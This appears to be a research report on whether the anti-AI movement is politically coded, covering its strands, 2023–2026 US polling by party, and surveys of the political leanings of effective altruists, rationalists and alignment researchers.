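# The politics of the anti-AI movement and how they affect who joins it

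## What does it mean to call the anti-AI movement politically coded?

The anti-AI movement is a collection of groups that oppose artificial intelligence (AI), or at least the speed at which companies are building it. Its members range from computer scientists who fear that AI will wipe out humanity to residents of small towns who do not want a data centre nearby. They have no common organisation and often disagree about what the danger is. Journalists, politicians and campaigners nonetheless argue about whether the movement belongs to the left, the right or neither. This matters because people may decide whether to join a cause, or believe its warnings, partly based on who else supports it.

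### The strands of the movement

AI-risk advocates campaign mainly about loss of human control over AI or about human extinction. Their groups differ more in method than in their view of the problem. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt work on the most powerful general-purpose systems, and keeps its protests legal. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Two former PauseAI activists started Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over tactics. Goldman (2026) recounts in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that they wanted civil disobedience and Elmore threw them out. ControlAI grew out of an AI start-up and, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, lobbies politicians instead of demonstrating.

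Unions and artists mostly want to protect jobs, pay and copyright. Hollywood's actors and writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won limits on digital replicas and machine-written scripts. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) describes the heads of many of the largest American unions denouncing "AI oligarchs" alongside Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. According to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*, about 800 writers, artists and musicians have signed Stealing Isn't Innovation, a campaign against training AI on copyrighted work without consent. Unions are divided, however. Levy's *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (2026) reports that building-trades unions have allied with the technology companies against local opponents of data centres.

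Child-safety campaigners worry that chatbots show teenagers unsuitable material and damage their mental health. They have supporters in both American parties. For example, the attorneys general of 44 states backed a 2024 bill to create a commission on preventing the use of AI to exploit children.

Opponents of data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI runs, probably outnumber the rest of the anti-AI movement. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania newsroom, counted more than 800 groups in 49 states fighting some 1,500 planned sites. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that hundreds of people attended a planning commission meeting about one proposed data centre in September 2025 in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, and over a hundred spoke against it. Six months later, according to the same source, the largest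 AI-safety protest in American history drew 200 people. A claim about the politics of "the movement" is therefore likely to be mostly about people who dislike data centres, unless the speaker specifies another strand.

LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) gives almost the same list for Britain: environmental opponents of data centres, creative workers, parents and PauseAI. Groups in the movement sometimes act together. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems, gathered signatures for a declaration of 34 principles on keeping humans in charge of AI. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* lists signatories including the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American Federation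 of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These groups find it harder to agree on anything more specific. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

### The quarrel over the label

PauseAI's organisers reject the name "anti-AI". When Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published its guide to the protest groups in late 2025, PauseAI supporters complained in the comments. One wrote that the group was "anti-AGI", and that this was a completely different thing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to match people at most mental work. The editors added a note that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI.

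The group's demand supports the complaint. PauseAI's *FAQ* proposes banning only general-purpose systems more powerful than today's, until developers can prove them safe and the public has democratic control of them. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. The *FAQ* also says that most people in PauseAI consider themselves techno-optimists, but it gives no figures.

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, lists "Luddite-coding" among the ways their movement could fail. By this they mean that the public comes to see PauseAI as hostile to technology and progress, like the English textile workers who fought the new machinery in the nineteenth century. To prevent this, they propose keeping well away from "general anti-AI sentiment". Michaël Trazzi, who organised the 200-person protest in San Francisco,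 made a similar choice. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he wrote to Understanding AI; he wanted a demand that employees of the AI companies could support.

The term is still useful because both reporters and opponents use it. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* is a letter attacking what its writer calls "the anti-AI coalition". Many people will first hear of PauseAI as part of the anti-AI movement, and their resulting assumptions about its politics are a large part of this report's subject. Narrower names, such as "AI safety" or "the pause movement", would leave out the actors, the parents and the residents of Howell. From here on, "the anti-AI movement" means all organised opposition to AI or to its present pace, including groups that would prefer another name. This definition blurs some differences between the groups. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology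 extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman that people easily conflate them, and he was concerned that campaigners for regulation would be lumped together with the violent fringe.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls this movement left-wing, or right-wing, may have any of four things in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One meaning of "politically coded" concerns the politics of the people who take part. A movement's composition is the share of its participants who hold each political identity, which researchers measure by handing out questionnaires at protests or surveying a membership list. The results depend on where the survey is done, since people at a march in San Francisco may differ politically from people at a zoning meeting in Michigan. They also need to be compared with the local population, because a crowd that is 80% left-leaning is unremarkable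 in a city where 80% of residents are too. A group's description of itself can't replace a survey. In Idealist's *PauseAI US*, a profile on a site for non-profit organisations, the group claims members "of all political affiliations", which may be true but doesn't show how many hold each one. Observing a crowd is not much more informative. A writer for The New Republic found a coalition of data-centre protesters "maddeningly hard to read"; one man there also ran a small anti-Trump protest, yet thought the data-centre issue cut across all political lines.

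Most people who worry about AI don't take part in the movement, so the politics of sympathisers is a separate question from the politics of activists. Pollsters study it by asking a representative sample the same question and comparing the answers by party. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents an August 2026 survey in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their own community, a gap of 24 points with a majority opposed in both parties. The gap on one issue is a poor guide to the gap on another, because someone can dread a data centre next door and still use a chatbot all day.

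Parties and their leaders also take positions on AI, which show in their bills, votes, platforms, speeches and campaign money. These positions only partly follow party lines. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced a bill to stop data-centre construction until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, while President Trump strongly supports construction. But Understanding AI counted two Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, among Sanders's potential allies. Democrats disagree among themselves too. *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centres, while a progressive state senator in her party had wanted three years. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American politicians and donors into six factions on AI. These alignments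 could still change. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape the elections. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties support ControlAI's call for stronger safeguards.

"Politically coded" best describes a movement that outsiders widely see as belonging to one political side, whatever its members' actual views. To measure this for the anti-AI movement, a researcher has to ask the public directly which party they think the protesters vote for, or how many in a hundred they think lean left. The answers can be badly wrong and still matter, since people act on them.

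Humans First, an American group that organises protests against data centres, calls itself conservative. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the small-government protest movement on the American right that began in 2009, and its spokesman, Chris Barron, spoke for Trump's campaign in 2016. Conservative outlets have disowned it anyway, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), an article in the partisan conservative outlet Townhall, makes this accusation. It cites as evidence that Green Party figures and activists close to the Democrats helped with the protests, that some people at one of them held signs against immigration enforcement, and that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, supplied the group's first staff and a start-up loan.

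The signs and the organisers are evidence about who took part, but only at a handful of sites. (Barron answered in Axios that Trump's own movement grew by converting people.) The loan is evidence about who paid. The Center for AI Safety is best known for a 2023 statement on the risks of AI, and its money proves a left-wing plot only to someone who already thinks fear of AI is left-wing. None of this shows how Kremer's supporters vote. A Townhall reader could still be convinced that a data-centre protest is a left-wing event, and if enough people believe that, the movement is coded left.

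Some people inside the movement form such impressions too. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could end humanity, went to a British protest that PauseAI held with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Afterwards he complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

### How the four come apart

Take a town of 1,000 people. All the numbers in this example are invented.

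| Invented figures | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| People in the town | 500 | 500 |
| Worried about AI | 250 | 250 |
| Worried people who join the movement | 20 | 5 |
| Joining rate among the worried | 8% | 2% |
| Share of the movement | 80% | 20% |

Half the people on the left and half on the right worry about AI, but 80% of the anti-AI movement is on the left. A journalist who visits the movement's meetings and a pollster who surveys the town can therefore both count correctly, yet the journalist will conclude that fear of AI is a left-wing concern and the pollster that it isn't partisan.

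The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning members is the product of three left-to-right ratios: the number of people on each side, the share of them who worry, and the share of the worried who join. Here that is 1 × 1 × 4, or four left-leaning members for every right-leaning one.

Now suppose that in a second town 400 of the 500 left-leaning people worry but only 100 of the 500 right-leaning people do, a gap of 60 points, and that 5% of the worried people on each side join. The movement again has 20 members from the left and 5 from the right (1 × 4 × 1). A survey of the 25 members would look identical in the two towns, but the explanations differ. In the first town, worried people on the left are more likely to join than worried people on the right, perhaps because the movement's image puts right-leaning people off, or because people join through friends and the founders' friends were on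 the left. In the second town, only the difference in worry needs explaining. A movement's composition alone therefore cannot show that its politics have driven anyone away.

The political leanings of those 25 people also don't show whether the movement is politically coded in the other two senses. The town's parties may have said nothing about AI. And if one of the five right-leaning members gives all the television interviews, most of the other 975 residents may think the movement is conservative.

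### Party cues and sorting

Parties can change all of these quantities through cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders about which position its supporters should see as theirs. Trump gave one before the 2026 elections when he said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre. A White House official gave another after Hochul's order by telling Axios that "Democrats want to stifle innovation", which signals to Republicans that a pause is a Democratic idea. Cues can also conflict. Talking Points Memo noted that many Republican candidates for Congress backed away from unrestricted construction as election day approached, so a Republican voter might hear one position from the president and another from the candidate on the ballot.

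Sorting happens when views on an issue come to line up with party membership. It can happen through cues, when supporters adopt their leaders' position, or because people change sides to suit their views. If 100 worried people in the first town switch from right to left, and 100 unworried people switch from left to right, then 350 of the 500 people on the left are worried, compared with 150 of the 500 on the right. That is a gap of 40 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

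That is different from views growing more extreme. The town had 500 worried people before the switch and has 500 after it, each as worried as before. If all 500 went from wanting safety tests to wanting a total ban, the gap would stay at zero as long as half of them were on each side. In everyday use, "polarisation" covers both changes, so the word doesn't make clear which one is meant.

Spotlight PA raised the possibility that opposition to data centres is in a "pre-partisan phase", before the tribal loyalties that have already shaped fights over climate and housing take hold. A shift to partisan opposition would be sorting, and it would happen if Republicans who now oppose data centres dropped their objections while Democrats who had none took them up, even if the total number of opponents stayed the same.

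## Are Democrats or Republicans more worried about AI?

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023. In 2026, Democrats were more worried on most poll questions, by margins ranging from about one point to more than 30 depending on the question. Americans as a whole are not keen on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one (Fortune, 2026), and 57% thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026).

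### How Democrats caught up

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a polling institute in Washington, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The share of Republicans was higher until the June 2025 survey of 5,023 respondents, when it was 50%. That was nine points lower than in 2023, which implies that about 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited that year. The gap of about 13 points between the parties in 2023 closed more because concern fell among Republicans than because it rose among Democrats.

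In mid-2025, AI looked like an unusually nonpartisan subject. Polls from 2026 suggest that Pew had surveyed the two parties just as Democrats were becoming more worried than Republicans. This is an inference, because the later polls use different questions, but Democrats are more worried in nearly all of them.

### Which worries divide the parties

The parties agree most when a question counts even mild concern. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Two months later the polling company YouGov asked how serious the risks were, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them "very serious." People who find AI only slightly troubling count as worried in the Wisconsin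 figures but not in YouGov's.

How strong a worry a survey asks about doesn't fully explain the size of the gap between the parties, though. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, covers two of the center's surveys. In the later one, from June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. The gap was slightly smaller for a *very* negative impact, which 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expected.

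The party gap also depends on which effect of AI a poll asks about. In Annenberg's poll, clear majorities of both parties thought AI's effect on children's online safety and on personal privacy was negative, with a party gap of 9 points. On the environment, the gap was 21 points (58% of Democrats, 37% of Republicans). In the spring survey, 57% of each party expected AI to help medical research. The environment was a partisan subject long before AI chatbots existed, so some of the 21-point gap probably has little to do with AI. The University of Chicago's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* offers some support for this. In that poll, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental impact of every industry listed, and the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

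Democrats are also more worried than Republicans that AI will increase economic inequality. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll in which 66% of Democrats saw a high risk of this from the growth of AI, compared with 36% of Republicans. The gap was much smaller on whether people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, which 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans considered a high risk. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and that it would eliminate many jobs.

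In the same poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction, the main concern of AI-risk advocates: 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. The 16-point gap is much smaller than the one on inequality, but it still means Democrats were two-thirds more likely than Republicans to see a high risk. If the parties were the same size and worried people in each were equally likely to join a campaign, its membership would be about 63% Democratic, leaving out independents, even if its politics put nobody off.

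*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI *could* destroy humanity. This doesn't conflict with the ABC results, because many people who accept that something could happen would not call it a high risk.

PauseAI's demand concerns the pace of AI, which two polls have asked about. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. It found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, while only 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly. A similar YouGov question in July got 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The gap was 12 points in July and 22 in September, but the pollsters and the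 wording differ, so this doesn't show that it nearly doubled. Neither question mentions a pause, and people can think companies are moving too fast without wanting a treaty to stop them. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation, but that the parties diverged on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

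Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to oppose new data centres, but nationally most Republicans oppose them too. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a New Hampshire reprint of the ABC article, reports that 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a new one in their own community. The gap was larger in Georgia, where the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more in general. One of the Republicans, Julie Durham, called data centres "necessary evils" and said she didn't want them to be as common as Dollar General discount stores.

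Annenberg's two 2026 surveys give the best evidence of how these views are changing, because 1,241 people took part in both. Between February–March and June–July, opposition to data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Both parties moved the same way and the gap shrank slightly, from 18 points to 15, whereas sorting would have widened it. The gaps on regulation and on AI's overall impact changed by only two points each, well within what chance could produce.

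A party gap has a larger margin of error than the poll it comes from, because it compares two smaller groups. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with little regulation or to impose strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. Light regulation seemed riskier to 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats, making this one of the few questions in 2026 on which Republicans sounded more cautious. But with roughly 400 voters from each party, the gap could be about 7 points higher or lower by chance, so it may not exist. Annenberg's 5-point gap on AI's overall impact may also be due to chance, once the survey's weighting is taken into account, but a 20-point gap would be too large to explain that way.

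Pollsters also differ in whom they count as a Democrat or a Republican. Pew and Annenberg include independents who lean towards a party. ABC and YouGov publish separate figures for independents. If those independents include leaners, the remaining Democrats and Republicans are more committed, which probably makes the gap between the parties somewhat wider in ABC's and YouGov's polls.

The main results are below. "D" or "R" in the gap column marks the party with the higher figure.

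| Date | Sample | Answer | Dem. | Rep. | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | about 59% | R +13 | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | 5,023 adults | The same | 51% | 50% | D +1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Light regulation is riskier than strict rules that might let China lead | 42% | 48% | R +6 | Napolitan News Service |
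| June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | D +5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | D +22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| July 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | D +12 | YouGov |
| 18–21 Sept. 2026 | US adults | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | D +24 | YouGov |
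| 24–28 Sept. 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | D +22 | Labow |
| 7–15 Oct. 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Opposes building more data centres | 79% | 47% | D +32 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| 9–13 Oct. 2026 | 2,545 adults (half for some questions) | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | D +16 | The Pulse of NH |
| 9–13 Oct. 2026 | As above | High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | D +16 | The Pulse of NH |
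| 9–13 Oct. 2026 | As above | Opposes a new data centre in own community | 81% | 58% | D +23 | The Pulse of NH |

### Wanting rules and trusting whoever writes them

Most Republicans want more regulation of AI, but few think Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Trump. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the spring survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. When asked whether Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better.

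The regulation question measures how much regulation people want, while the Harris question had them choose between two politicians whom most of them had voted for or against 16 months earlier. Few partisans prefer the other side's candidate on any issue, so the 65-point gap is easier to interpret alongside the answers on other issues. Annenberg asked about eight, and the gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation had the smallest gap. On AI, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump; on immigration, 7% and 6% did. So most of the 65-point gap reflects party loyalty, which was a little weaker on AI than on the other issues.

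If 53% of Republicans want more regulation and only 8% think Harris would have done better, then at least 45% want more regulation but don't think she would have done better. A campaigner for AI laws might win these people over, but probably not by criticising Trump.

Answers to the regulation question also reflect party loyalty. Trump was president in 2026, so a Democrat may have said the government had done too little partly because they disapproved of most of what it did. Pew's figures on trust point to the same problem. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats evidently had no general objection to regulators. Repeating the question about the United States under a Democratic president would show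 how much of the difference came from who was in office.

Asking people to choose between the government and the companies avoids some of this. In Georgia, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves. Durham told the paper that the government and companies should both be accountable.

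Trump's handling of AI divides Republicans from each other as well as from Democrats. According to an ABC article reprinted by The Pulse of NH, 92% of Democrats disapproved of it. About six in ten Republicans identify with Trump's MAGA movement, and 80% of them approved. Other Republicans split almost evenly, with 49% approving and 50% disapproving. Support for building data centres nationally was also highest among MAGA Republicans, at 53%.

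Neither party has yet won the public's trust to deal with AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. In the ABC poll the Democrats led by 26% to 19%, with 49% trusting neither, whereas in April the parties had been about level. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll of voters. These leads are small, and polls taken within about a month of each other differ on which party is ahead.

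### Companies and jobs

Republicans and Democrats have also moved further apart in their views of AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. These are points on a reputation score, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage-point gaps elsewhere. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had a one-point gap. It ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

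Axios notes that Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let it use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The refusal may have won over some Democrats who dislike the other companies' closeness to Trump, although the ratings alone can't establish this. The ratings do suggest that many people judge AI companies partly by the companies' politics. A Democrat who rates OpenAI poorly may be objecting to its ties to the White House rather than to its technology.

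Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. Republicans were still the most trusting political group, but their trust fell the most. Among all Americans, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%.

Democrats are also more worried about their own jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The gap is smaller in Axios's figures, where 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

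Democrats and Republicans do different work, which could explain some of this. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) tested this idea on a related gap, in how often they use AI at work. In the Gallup Workforce Panel, a repeated survey of workers, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in the first quarter of 2026. After the researchers adjusted for education, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. When they also compared people within the same occupation and industry, Republicans were more likely to be frequent users.

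Bloom and Makridis conclude that Democrats use AI more than Republicans mainly because of schooling and jobs, since Democrats more often work in occupations exposed to AI and for employers who encourage it. For example, if most accountants were Democrats and most plumbers were Republicans, Democrats would use AI more even if party had no effect on how much any accountant or plumber used it.

Fear of losing a job to AI was the exception. Throughout 2025, Bloom and Makridis found no reliable difference between the parties in how likely workers thought this was. By the first quarter of 2026, there was a 4.2-point gap that education and occupation did not explain. They suggest that beliefs about AI may be starting to diverge faster than people's circumstances. This is an early sign, because the gap is small and recent. Annenberg's 18-point gap is not adjusted for occupation, so it probably overstates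 how much party itself affects job worries.

Age is another possible explanation, because younger Americans are both more left-leaning and more pessimistic about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. That 17-point gap is more than three times the party gap on the same question. The gap by AI use was larger still, with 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expecting a negative impact, compared with 29% of heavy users.

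Views on regulation, however, differed more by party than by age or AI use. The party gap was 22 points, compared with 8 between non-users and heavy users and 4 between the youngest and oldest groups. Party is a weak predictor of whether someone expects AI to go badly, but a much better predictor of whether they think the government has done enough.

### Party, ideology and beliefs about who loses

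Two academic surveys appear to conflict on whether politics shapes opinions on AI. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors found that beliefs about AI already divided voters along party lines. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology poorly predicted how people wanted to regulate AI.

In a study published in Public Opinion Quarterly, Borwein and her co-authors asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help and whom it would hurt, with questions such as whether it would raise or lower prices and whether it would assist or replace workers. Caltech dates the fieldwork to November 2023, earlier than the publication date suggests.

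The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their combination of answers rather than by traits such as age or income. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the method produced four belief systems. People in the most favourable group thought AI would complement workers and give consumers cheaper and better products. A large part of the public saw AI as a threat, and expected companies to replace workers' skills to save money while consumers also lost out.

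These beliefs predicted which policies people preferred. People who felt threatened favoured delaying or preventing job losses, through heavy regulation or bans on some automated systems, for example. Optimists preferred to help workers adapt with measures such as retraining. Borwein and colleagues concluded that the beliefs already lined up with party preferences, which would make it easy for politicians to exploit them.

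In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents saw nine pairs of invented proposals and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI or to promote innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge of the rules, and worked at either the national or the international level. These features varied at random, so the researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

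Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal to protect people than one to promote innovation, an effect roughly four times as large as that of either of the other two features. This preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly.

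Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that left-leaning people would favor government control more than right-leaning people, but the difference was modest. Ideology didn't strongly predict views on safety or international rules either. A separate question about whether AI needed regulation at all showed no significant link with ideology.

The two teams' results differ partly because they measured politics differently. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and left out people in the centre when they compared left with right. An American can favour more equal incomes and still vote Republican, so an ideology score and a party label can give different results. The two teams also asked about different things. A Democrat and a Republican may both choose the safer proposal but disagree over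 whether AI will take people's jobs and whether the government should try to prevent that. The surveys were also two years apart, and Pew's evidence suggests that during that time the parties had changed places or were about to.

Combining seven countries could also hide a real division in one of them. The 2,012 Americans were about 14% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents. If left and right differed by 20 points on some question in the United States and did not differ in the other six countries, the combined gap would be only about 3 points, which a researcher could reasonably call weak. An answer about public ownership also means something different in China than in Georgia.

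The study doesn't show whether the British or German left worries more about AI than the right, because it compares left with right only for all seven countries combined. It does show that people in both countries strongly prefer safety to innovation.

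## What are the politics of the people who campaign against AI?

AI-risk advocates are probably far more left-leaning than the Americans who share their worries, while opponents of data centres include many Republicans. The evidence for both claims is indirect. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how members of PauseAI, Stop AI or ControlAI vote, or of the politics of people at any march against AI. The best substitutes are surveys of the communities many AI-risk advocates came from, along with reporters' accounts of marches and meetings.

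### Effective altruists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many AI-risk advocates, and some of their money, come from it. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, New York Times, April 2026) describes newcomers to the anti-AI movement finding established organisations with EA ties. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, fund some of these organisations.

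In the 2024 EA Survey, which 2,078 effective altruists took, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre right, while 7.3% were libertarians. That is about 16 left-leaning people for every right-leaning one. In YouGov's *Political Viewpoint*, a poll of 3,288 American adult citizens at the end of 2024, 26% placed themselves on the left, 24% in the centre and 34% on the right. The comparison is loose, since effective altruists live in many countries and YouGov didn't offer "libertarian" as an answer, but neither difference could explain a gap this size.

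Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* reports an even more lopsided split, with 76.6% of respondents left-leaning and 2.9% right-leaning. This was slightly further left than in 2019. Of all respondents, 36.8% chose "left" and 39.8% chose "centre left". By 2024 the "left" share had fallen by 28.8% of its 2022 level, which implies that about 26% chose "left" and about 44% "centre left".

Some of this change came from people relabelling themselves. The researchers could trace 228 people who had chosen "left" in 2022 and answered again in 2024, and 61 of them had moved to "centre left". Of the 292 traceable people who had chosen "centre left" in 2022, only 7 had moved to "left", while 32 had moved to the centre.

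Right-of-centre respondents from 2022 were less likely than left-of-centre ones to reappear in the 2024 data. Of the 79 people who had chosen "right" or "centre right" in 2022, 67 (85%) were missing in 2024, compared with 75% of people on the left and centre left. At the left's rate, 59 would have been missing, so the finding depends on about eight people. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in 20. Someone missing from the data may also still be an effective altruist who skipped the survey or gave a different email address.

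The right-leaning share nonetheless rose from 2.9% to 4.5%. If everyone answered the politics question, the number of right-leaning respondents fell from about 103 in 2022 to about 94 in 2024. Their share went up because the total number of respondents fell by about 40%.

Readers of the 2022 results argued about what the imbalance meant. One, who placed himself on the libertarian centre right, wrote that many people would treat such a strong skew in race or sex as evidence of discrimination. Another called it an artefact, arguing that EA attracts educated urban professionals, who call themselves "left" to signal that they belong. Moss offered a more testable explanation: about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of EA. This difference in awareness may well be part of the answer, but it would still leave a ratio of about eight to one to explain.

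### Rationalists and alignment researchers

Many of the arguments about AI and extinction took shape among the rationalists, a mostly online community interested in how to reason better. LessWrong, a web forum that is one of the community's main meeting places, ran a census of its users in 2023. Of the roughly 490 people who chose a political label, 32.3% chose "liberal", 25.2% "libertarian", 22.3% "social democrat" and 2.0% "conservative". Libertarians were more than three times as common there as among effective altruists, while conservatives were about as rare in both groups.

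The other is Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports that 5,975 readers took the blog's latest survey. *the general social survey and the acx survey* compares their answers with those of the American public and finds that 65% of readers were Democrats, 10% Republicans and 22% something else, such as libertarian or socialist. Among the public, the figures were 28%, 26% and 3%, and most of the rest were independents. The writer warns readers to be suspicious of the analysis, which relied heavily on AI-written code. Among people who named one of the two main parties, 87% of blog readers were Democrats, compared with 52% of the public. This comparison avoids the question of how each survey defined an independent.

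Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, are closer to the subject. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, surveyed about 125 of them and about 250 effective altruists who did other work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative. The company found nearly all of the respondents by posting on LessWrong and an effective altruism forum and offering to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. At least one person who answered as an alignment researcher later doubted they had done enough alignment work to count as one.

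| Survey | People who took it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EA Survey 2022* | 3,567 | 76.6% | 2.9% |
| EA Survey 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 4.5% |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 558 | 61% liberal, social democrat or socialist | 3% conservative or reactionary |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | about 55% progressive | 4 people |
| AE Studio, effective altruists, 2024 | about 250 | about 80% progressive | 2 people |
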